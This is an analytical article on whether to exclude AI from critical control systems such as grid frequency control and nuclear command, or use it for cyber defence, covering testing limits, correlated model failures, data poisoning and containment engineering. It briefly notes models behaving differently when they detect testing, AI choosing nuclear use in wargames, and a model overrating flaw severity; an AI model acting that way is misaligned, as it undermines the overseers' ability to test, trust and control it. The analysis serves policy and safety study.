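# Keeping AI out of critical control systems as a way to reduce risk

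## What it means to keep AI out of a control loop

A few technical systems, such as nuclear command and power grid control, can do irreversible or very widespread harm if someone misdirects them. People who worry about AI risk add the systems that store model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies the weights can run the model. One proposal to reduce the danger is to keep AI out of such systems. A rival proposal is to use AI to defend them. Most real policies fall between the two, barring AI from some jobs and allowing it in others, so "keeping AI out" has to be defined before anyone can judge whether it works.

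### One loop, on a power grid

A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing a system's state, deciding what to do and acting to change it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on industrial computing, describes the usual hardware. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction.

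On a grid the property that matters most is frequency. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the machines slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. Lecture notes from Iowa State University point out that this makes frequency a convenient signal for regulating the imbalance. Governors on the individual machines respond first. A slower loop, automatic generation control, then tidies up across a whole region:

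1. Sense: meters report the frequency and the power flowing to and from neighbouring regions.
2. Interpret: a computer combines the two into one number, the area control error.
3. Decide: an algorithm divides the correction among the generators that take part.
4. Act: the computer sends those generators "raise" or "lower" signals, and the next set of readings shows the effect.

In its simplest form the error is

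$$\text{ACE} = (P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\text{scheduled}}) + B\,(f_{\text{actual}} - f_{\text{scheduled}})$$

where $P$ is the region's net export of power, $f$ is frequency and $B$ converts a frequency deviation into megawatts. Suppose a region has agreed to export 500 megawatts and is exporting 450, while frequency is 0.02 hertz low and $B$ is 1,000 megawatts per hertz. The error is −50 − 20 = −70 megawatts, and the computer tells generators to produce more. According to IEEE's *Automatic generation control*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, the signals go out every 2 to 4 seconds, and the idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century.

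No person approves each signal. Operators work in slower loops above this one, adjusting schedules and set points. Relays below it disconnect customers automatically if frequency falls too far. NIST says cycle times for such nested loops range from milliseconds to minutes, and that people may be unable to meet the faster timings reliably.

### Operational technology and nuclear command

The machinery in this example is operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers often map it with the Purdue model, which sorts devices into levels. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators. Level 1 holds local controllers, typically small rugged computers that run one machine or process. Level 2 supervises a single process and includes the operators' screens, level 3 supervises a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. AI is already used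 at most of these levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, describe small predictive models running inside some level 1 controllers, and models at levels 2 and 3 that spot failing equipment or recommend actions to operators. They say language models are used mostly at levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the plant.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, procedures and people a government uses to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, divide the American version into sensors, command and control, transport (the communications) and "shooters", meaning the missiles, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate systems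 on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 also runs as a loop. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missile. A warning system combines data from both, which deliberately use different physics, and reports to the president and military leaders. The president decides, and the communications carry any order to the forces. An intercontinental missile arrives in less than half an hour, so the president has minutes to decide, compared with seconds in grid control.

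The boundaries of NC3 are vague. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that most of the American systems also serve conventional forces. Anyone drafting a ban on AI in "nuclear" systems therefore has to decide how it applies to a satellite or data link that serves both.

### What counts as AI

CISA and ASD's ACSC use a definition of AI from US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Read literally, the definition includes the grid loop above. It also includes ladder logic, the fixed if-then routines that industrial controllers have long used to run pumps and conveyor belts, and the two agencies do class ladder logic as a form of AI. They focus, however, on three newer technologies. Machine learning systems derive their behaviour from data,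 without a programmer writing each rule. Large language models are machine learning systems that take instructions in ordinary language and generate a response. Agents are software that uses such models to make decisions and act by itself.

Missile warning has also long relied on computers. In the late 1950s the American SAGE network, one of the first computer networks, linked early warning to the centres that directed interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, traces rule-based AI in American and Soviet nuclear command back to the cold war. Such software identifies a launch, works out the trajectory and passes the result to human operators to validate. It also helps transmit launch orders.

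Banning everything that fits the legal definition of AI would shut down automatic generation control and much of missile warning. It is more workable to distinguish rules that a person wrote and can read from behaviour that a model learned from data. SIPRI calls the older, rule-based systems predictable and transparent for this reason. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) argues that deep learning, the layered form of machine learning behind today's leading models, brings different and larger problems. So when people argue about excluding AI, they usually mean machine learning, language models and agents.

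Even that line is unclear in some cases. A demand forecast based on regression could be classed as either old-fashioned statistics or simple machine learning. A controller can run hand-written rules but include one learned model. A language model can also write ladder logic. The finished program is then as readable as any other and contains no AI when it runs, although AI produced it.

### Five roles from which AI can be barred

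Exclusion is a deliberate rule or design that keeps AI out of a stated part of a control loop. Its effect depends mainly on which part it covers, and there are at least five possibilities.

| Role | On a power grid | In nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Choosing which customers to cut off in a shortage | Choosing whether to launch |
| Carrying out a decision | Sending the command that opens a breaker | Routing the order to the forces |
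| Advising the person who decides | Forecasting demand, recommending a switching plan | Judging whether a radar track is a missile, setting out options |
| Being connected to the system at all | Reading plant data over a live link | Reading warning data over a live link |
| Writing or maintaining its software | Drafting or patching controller code | Drafting or patching code for sensors and communications |

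Whether AI is in a control loop depends on which roles count. At a hypothetical utility, an engineer personally approves every switching operation and ordinary software carries it out. But the engineer works from a plan that a machine learning model recommended, and the contractor who last updated the control software used a coding agent. AI is outside this loop if only deciding and carrying out operations count, but inside it if advice, connection or software also count. The utility's managers could therefore say "no AI in the loop" in good faith, a critic could call that false, and each would be partly right.

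The managers may also not know that their equipment contains AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and they advise operators to require vendors to disclose it. A rule against installing AI does little to keep out AI that comes with the equipment.

Nuclear policy has the same ambiguity. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. That policy rules out the first role in the table for AI but encourages the third. Nuclear-armed states broadly agree on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that these states have yet to define which actions this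 covers.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

The terms for human involvement come largely from the debate on autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision.

The US Defense Department's definitions are specific to weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons, a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies, even though it uses autonomous functions after launch, because a person picked the target. These categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. The phrase "human in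 the loop" is even looser for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) finds no agreed definitions or limits on how states may use AI tools in nuclear operations.

Keeping a human in a control loop is different from keeping AI out of it. The relay that disconnects customers when grid frequency collapses has no human in its loop and, in its traditional form, no machine learning either. When a president reads a threat assessment written by a language model and then makes a decision, both a human and AI are in the loop. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but a promise to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee that AI is kept out.

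### Air gaps, separation, isolation and diodes

Keeping AI disconnected from a control system is largely a question of wiring. A glossary from CISA (2020) defines an air gap as an interface where two systems have no physical connection and data crosses only by hand, under human control. This rules out any network connection, but people can still carry data across, for example on a USB stick. Commercial usage is broader. TechTarget's *air gapping*, an explainer for IT staff, includes "logical" air gaps, where encryption or access rights separate systems on the same network. These don't meet CISA's stricter definition.

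ASD's ACSC (2026) also distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a system from all other networks and keep it running. A plant that owns all its switches may still be unable to do this, for instance if its machines depend on the head office for their clock signal or logins. A plant that can isolate itself may stay connected normally and disconnect only when a threat appears. The Australian centre describes how a fictitious electricity transmission company might isolate its OT in five steps. The company first ends remote workers' access to OT, then remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts the links between OT and everything that isn't OT, then the less important links to other OT networks, and finally all remaining links.

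A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass in one direction only. An outward-facing diode sends plant readings to analysts without giving anyone a path back in. However, many communication protocols require a reply, and ASD's ACSC warns that a badly deployed diode can drop these handshakes and harm operations.

All of these measures predate the debate about AI, and they address some of the five roles better than others. An air gap prevents a model on an outside network from connecting directly to the control system, but it doesn't protect against a model already inside a device or model-written code that an engineer brings in on a USB stick. An outward-facing data diode lets an AI system outside the plant study the plant's data and advise the operators, but gives it no direct way to act on that advice.

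### Three positions

Supporters of exclusion want AI kept out of the most dangerous control loops, because an error or a hijacked model there could do irreversible harm. Supporters of AI-based defence want AI in or alongside the systems that run those loops to find flaws, detect intrusions, interpret warnings and respond to attacks, because attackers will use AI whatever defenders do. Supporters of partial exclusion would bar AI from making decisions and acting on them, but allow it in specified supporting roles.

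Much of their disagreement is about facts. They dispute whether requiring a human decision or removing a physical connection keeps AI's influence out, and how much safety and performance exclusion gives up. They also dispute whether a government or company can stick to exclusion while its rivals do not, and whether an outsider could check.

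## The case for keeping AI out

The strongest arguments for keeping AI out of critical control systems come from people in different fields. Arms control advocates worry about nuclear weapons. Safety engineers worked out the limits of software testing long before language models existed. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US Energy Department laboratory, wants to limit what an attacker can reach in a power grid or water system, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Few of them want AI out of everything, and some would not call themselves supporters of exclusion.

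### Harm that nobody can undo

Engineers make most technologies safe by learning from failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer fixes the rest of the fleet. This works only if the failure leaves someone in a position to learn from it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, raised this problem in a speech on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026). He said that "for some failures, there may not be a second chance" and warned against assuming that the United States would recover from a nuclear failure as it had from the attacks.

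Because a launch cannot be undone, any unreliable part of a launch system is a concern, whether or not it contains AI. New technology is a particular concern because someone has to establish beforehand that it will fail rarely enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a rule for how much evidence to require. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers a wrong approval 100 times worse than a needless delay. If an unsafe system would fail in one trial in 100, and an acceptable one in one trial in 200, the regulator should require 915 trials without a failure. If both failure rates are 100 times lower, it should require about 92,000.

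The number of trials in Kaur's formula grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. A regulator who counts a wrong approval as a million times worse than a delay needs about three times as many trials as one who counts it as 100 times worse. The number grows much faster as failures become rarer, and the failures that matter most in nuclear command are very rare.

### What a clean test record proves

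A simpler rule shows how expensive. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at surgeons, recommends it to anyone tempted to call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance that $n$ trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

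$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. People call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
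| 5 | 45% |
| 520 | 0.57%, or 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14%, or 1 in 701 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because the shortcut is too crude for so few trials.)

The second and third rows use the sizes of real AI test suites. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 items, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 requests would pass all of AdvBench about 95% of the time. The first row is closer to the situation in nuclear command, where there have been only a handful of serious alarms about an attack, most of them false alarms during the cold war. An AI system that had read five of them correctly could still have a failure rate of 45%.

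The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that the test inputs resemble those in real use, that the system stays the same afterwards, and that the testers recognise every failure. Most of these assumptions are hard to meet in AI tests. Prompts often come in families of near-copies, so their results may not be independent. In one of Kaur's illustrations, families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 between their results cut the effective number of trials by a factor of 3.4, which would raise the three million trials to about ten million. If the test inputs differ from the real ones, the bound covers only the test inputs. Models can also behave differently when they detect signs of testing.

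Bishop (2015), a safety engineer, put the cost of a doubtful assumption in one line of an email. In the worst case a system always fails when the assumptions are wrong, so its expected failure probability is

$$P(\text{assumptions wrong}) \times 1 + P(\text{assumptions right}) \times \text{bound}$$

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the tests were unrealistic in some important way, we can't use them to establish that the risk of failure is much below one in 1,000, even if millions of trials went well.

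These problems predate AI and also affect ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on a paper they wrote about such software after regulators required some aircraft equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that would take three billion hours of clean operation, or about 340,000 years. They concluded that nobody could validate complex software to that standard before it went into service, and twenty years later they still thought so. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now whether the simulation, and the program that checks the software's output, could be trusted.

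That doubt is especially serious for nuclear command. According to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole American system during a real crisis, so war games and exercises are "crucial, yet insufficient". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that older safety reviews assumed governments could adequately test and validate new technologies, which may no longer be true. It recommends a new kind of independent review rather than a ban.

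The testing argument is weaker outside nuclear command. At one signal every 4 seconds, a new controller for automatic generation control on a power grid would complete three million cycles in under five months. Those cycles are far from independent, and performance on an ordinary day is weak evidence of how the controller would behave in the hour before a blackout. But a utility can at least begin with one generator, watch what happens and expand slowly, whereas nuclear launch decisions can't be phased in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this gradual approach for self-driving cars, in which staged deployment limits the risk early on while safe driving gradually tightens the estimate of future failures.

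Testers can also search for rare failures deliberately. Kaur considers a skilled team whose methods would expose 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team to find a problem provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 failure. But confirming the 90% rate requires trying the team's methods on a model known to have the fault, and it isn't clear what model could serve this purpose when the fault is misreading a nuclear crisis. The claim that rare events cannot be tested for is therefore too strong in general, but close to right for nuclear warning.

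### When every copy is wrong together

Designers usually deal with an unreliable part by adding a second one. If two independent checkers each miss one threat in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million. Two copies of one AI model given the same data will tend to miss the same threats, so the second copy adds little protection.

Forecasting experiments suggest how large the effect is. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model bet against each other on the answers to questions and had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone.

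Buying AI from several suppliers gives limited protection, because different companies' models tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those models are now old, and some had probably seen a few of the answers in training. But the problem may be getting worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), this matters most for layered defences, because their reliability depends on the layers failing under different conditions.

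One study is less discouraging about AI writing code, which is the last of the five roles from which a rule can bar it. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 students independently write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs, written in three languages by models from several companies, on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

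Even so, redundancy helped. When Ron and his co-authors combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million to 131, and about two thirds of the combinations had no failures. Shared errors therefore remove much of the benefit of backups, but not all of it, and human programmers share errors too. AI differs mainly in scale, because one model can run in hundreds of control rooms at once and a bad update can reach all of them on the same day.

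### Inputs that an enemy chooses

The rule of three applies to failures that happen by chance, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If one input in a million fools a warning system, three million random tests may miss it, and an enemy who finds it can use it every time, probably against every copy of the model. A low average failure rate is therefore little reassurance against a capable opponent.

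Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that using AI in nuclear operations risks data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a model uses, and new openings for cyberattacks during a crisis. Shanahan (2025) adds that errors can spread. When several models feed each other's inputs, a small mistake in one can grow into a large one by the time it reaches a commander. Stressed people with little time are also prone to automation bias, meaning they accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

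Shanahan's other example, an enemy faking a video of a leader making threats, is a weaker argument for keeping AI out, because that attack works on people whether or not their own government uses AI.

### Limiting what an AI can reach

An AI system does physical damage only if it produces a harmful output and something carries that output to the equipment. Developers train and test models to prevent harmful outputs, while exclusion keeps those outputs from reaching the equipment. The main advantage of exclusion is that it works even if nobody knows why the AI went wrong. The AI can damage only what it can reach, whether it has a bug, has been hijacked by an intruder, or is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

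*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial by Kimball, proposes that AI used in nuclear early warning and launch systems remain "physically disconnected" from launch authority. Kimball would also keep AI-assisted software out of choosing targets for nuclear war plans. He suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation.

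However, an AI with no connection to the equipment can still affect it through people who act on its output. Shanahan's main message in a 2026 speech was that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", and less from anyone giving it authority over the weapons. Disconnecting early-warning AI from launch authority does not stop a general from reading out its confident but mistaken assessment. Anyone who takes the argument from reach seriously therefore has to consider AI's advisory role too, and Kimball's proposal leaves AI in early warning.

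INL has turned the idea of limiting reach into a working method for infrastructure. Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) starts from the assumption that if a skilled and determined attacker targets a network, it "can and will be penetrated", as Idaho National Laboratory puts it. Owners then work backwards from the worst outcomes in four phases:

1. Consequence prioritisation: they name the functions that must not fail and the events that would be catastrophic.
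2. System-of-systems analysis: they trace how each function is actually delivered.
3. Consequence-based targeting: they work out how an attacker could use those dependencies to cause the event.
4. Mitigations and protections: they change the engineering so that the attack can't produce the worst result.

At a hypothetical power station, the worst event the managers can think of is a steam turbine that spins too fast and breaks apart. They find that the controller and the backup that should stop the turbine both run on software and share a network, so an intruder could disable both. They then fit a mechanical trip, which contains no software and cuts off the steam above a certain speed. An AI system could still adjust the turbine for efficiency every day, but neither it nor an attacker who hijacked it could push the turbine past that speed.

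CCE is one form of a broader practice, cyber-informed engineering, in which designers remove such weaknesses while a system is still being designed. Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively*, a trade press article, describes CCE as the first operational version of the practice. CCE is slow, and a fact sheet from Idaho National Laboratory (2021) allows 9 to 12 months for one organisation, with four to six site meetings of two or three days each.

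AI has given the laboratory a new reason to promote the method. Steffenson, who manages INL's research on cyber-enabled sabotage, wrote *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* in response to Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and to Project Glasswing, the industry coalition that followed. Steffenson argues that functions that must not fail should not depend on winning an endless digital contest, but says the goal is "not to disconnect systems wholesale". A plant can stay connected, and presumably use AI, as long as the consequences of an attack stay limited.

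Steffenson also says that redesign is becoming more competitive as the cost of digital defence rises, but gives no figures. In *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Peterson (2021), a specialist in control-system security, found much to like in CCE but was disappointed that, despite its name, it was "not primarily a consequence reduction methodology". CCE also seems to suit machines better than decisions, since a mechanical trip can limit the speed of a turbine but no similar device can limit what a president concludes from a radar track.

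### People and old software fail too

One objection is that most of this applies equally to the people and software already in place. Nobody has tested a president on three million warnings. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about conventional software, and Knight and Leveson's programmers were human. By this argument, if a lack of testing disqualifies AI, it should also disqualify the officers and the decades-old programs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the prevailing worries about AI in nuclear systems are "not unfounded" but cover only a small part of what analysts should be discussing.

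Kimball answers that the world is already exposed to irrational behaviour by the few people who can order a nuclear attack, and "we cannot allow computer hallucinations to complicate the equation". This is a good answer if AI only adds sources of error. But AI could also remove one, by catching a false alarm that a tired officer would have believed.

The record of the present arrangements is another possible answer, but it is weak evidence. Rival states have held nuclear weapons for more than 75 years without an accidental launch leading to war. If each year is treated as a trial, then by the rule of three, 75 years without such an accident are consistent with a risk of up to 4% a year. At that rate, an accident would become more likely than not within about 17 years. Even that bound is doubtful, because conditions varied considerably from year to year.

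The case for exclusion is sometimes stronger when AI is compared with old software. Littlewood and Strigini note that a nuclear reactor's protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. Engineers can read all of it and may be able to prove that it does what it should. Nobody can do this for a large language model. But this advantage depends on the software being small, and many old systems are large. Littlewood and Strigini cite air traffic control, with its massive layers of interacting programs, as an example of the other extreme.

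The remaining argument is about the burden of proof. Because testing is limited, nobody can demonstrate beforehand that AI would do better than the people and programs it would join or replace, though this doesn't show that it would do worse. Shanahan concludes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, though he also says that humans will always be "highly fallible" and does not aim to stop the military from adopting AI. When a mistake is irreversible and the present arrangement is tolerable, it is reasonable to require proof that AI would do better before adopting it. This reasoning fits the launch decision fairly well, but it fits a power company less well if attackers are already using AI to search its old software for flaws, because the risk of leaving things as they are is then rising too.

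## The case for defending critical systems with AI

Supporters of AI-based defence think critical systems are already full of undiscovered flaws, and that AI has made it much cheaper to search for them. They conclude that a utility that bars AI would fall behind intruders who use it.

Katherine Sutton, a senior Pentagon cyber official, made the military version of this argument in a talk, the transcript of which was published by the Lexington Institute (2026), a defence think tank. She wants the Pentagon to automate its cyber defences because an operator who spends hours at a screen is too slow against opponents with AI.

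Supporters want AI to do four main jobs. It could find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. It could learn what a system's sensor readings and network traffic normally look like and flag anything unusual. It could respond to an intrusion within seconds, for example by cutting off a hijacked computer. And it could sort information fast enough to give decision-makers more time. There is plenty of public evidence about the first job and much less about the other three.

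### A contest with planted flaws

The best controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that search software for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) and write patches for them. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a technical paper on automatic repair, teams could not intervene after deploying their systems, and each system had a limited budget for computing and language models. The organisers checked the patches by hand afterwards.

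A typical search has four steps:

1. The system bombards a program with malformed inputs, some of which a language model suggests, until one makes it crash.
2. The crash shows that the flaw is real and where it lies.
3. A language model writes a patch.
4. The system runs the same input again, along with the program's ordinary tests, to check that the patch works and breaks nothing else.

The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew how many there were to find. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, notes that an earlier DARPA contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture.

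According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average. Their systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

These are joint totals, so an operator running only one of the systems would probably find fewer flaws. DARPA advertises a cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be just a proof that a flaw exists. Total spending on computing and models was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws, including the work that seven teams duplicated.

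DARPA then offered up to $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger and less controlled. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and committed $100 million in usage credits. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

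Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model often overrated the severity.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By late May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company pointed out that maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. It acknowledged that many maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow down.

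By November, being early was a weaker excuse. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analysed Anthropic's public records, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the counts:

| Stage, November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
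| Reported to maintainers but not fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had publicly fixed about 4% of the distinct flaws in the ledger. Many entries were recent, since Anthropic had added 4,613 after Garrity's previous analysis in September. But the ledger already held about 2,700 entries in September, and only 15 more fixes appeared over roughly the next two months.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained that almost nothing was getting patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

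Supporters have a good answer to the concern about slow patching, but not to the one about secrecy. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They could fix the code themselves, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. AI therefore helps most where an organisation controls its code and employs people to repair it, which few power or water companies do.

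### Equipment that can rarely be patched

A utility typically buys its control software from vendors, and much of its equipment is old. Operators often struggle to test patches on customised devices, if the devices can take patches at all, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Firmware, the software built into a device, often comes only as binary machine code, which is harder for AI to analyse than the source code programmers write. Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, had to build an entirely new system to examine the firmware of medical devices.

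Operators have also been slow to try the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work in their plants, some thought their human teams were good enough, and others couldn't get permission.

AI can still help such operators indirectly. Vendors build open-source packages into their devices, so a fix to a package can eventually reach equipment whose maker never used AI. The winning team found flaws in U-Boot, a program that starts embedded devices, and another finalist found Linux flaws that could have let hackers cripple devices common in critical infrastructure. The contest systems can also check a patch before anyone installs it, which matters to an operator who fears a bad patch will stop the plant.

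More direct efforts are recent. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including some in power and water. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the company began a programme with 11 firms in October to bring Claude to defenders of operational technology.

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a 20-year-old substation controller whose manufacturer has closed, so nobody will write a patch. The utility now knows which of its thousand devices to deal with first, and it can put a filter in front of the controller, disconnect it or replace it. Knowing this is useful, but the protection comes from the kind of engineering that Idaho National Laboratory recommends.

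Monitoring suits old equipment better, because software can watch the traffic to a device without changing the device. But field results are scarce. Anthropic's example is from banking, where Mythos Preview helped one partner detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

### More data and more time in nuclear command

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear operations, also wants AI partly for network defence. General Cotton told senators that AI should help staff notice attempted intrusions into the nuclear command network (NC3) and respond in time (*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, 2025). The command is piloting standardised cyber monitoring for NC3 at Congress's direction.

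Cotton's better-known arguments concern data and time. In November 2024, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Cotton said that AI would let the command keep terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor". Cotton also said that if a president asked how to carry out a decision, it would be much better to return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. If a missile were already on its way, options that took two hours would come too late. Staff can prepare plans in advance, but they can't foresee every crisis.

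Cotton calls the benefit "decision space" and insists that AI must never make the decision itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In the same speech, he asked for research into AI errors that cascade from one model to another, unexpected behaviour, and AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly.

Faster staff work can give a president more time to think, but only if the president uses the time saved for thinking. That time disappears if advisers come to expect an answer within minutes, so it matters whether AI speeds up preparing options or choosing between them. Cotton's example is about preparing them.

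Some officers would go further. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a panel in 2025 that AI should choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of many signal paths an enemy had compromised. AI would then help carry out a launch order, which partial exclusion would forbid.

### Predicting an enemy's response

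Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, makes the boldest claim for AI as an adviser. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, he argues that nuclear strategy is fundamentally about anticipating how an adversary will respond, and that if AI can do this better than people, it is irresponsible not to use it.

Peters imagines a model that combines profiles of Chinese leaders with their objectives, their forces and what they believe is at stake. American planners ask it what would happen if they destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. It gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input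 among several. Peters would never let AI choose the targets or the course of action, and cites King's College London wargames in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts.

The accuracy of such forecasts would be hard to check. The invented forecast gives a 12% chance of a nuclear response. By a standard statistical calculation, it would take more than a hundred comparable crises to tell whether the true figure was 12% or 6%. Peters describes the contingencies in question as "extreme and largely unprecedented", so no such record exists. Developers could test a model on smaller events, such as responses to sanctions or border clashes, but they would have to assume that its skill carried over to nuclear war.

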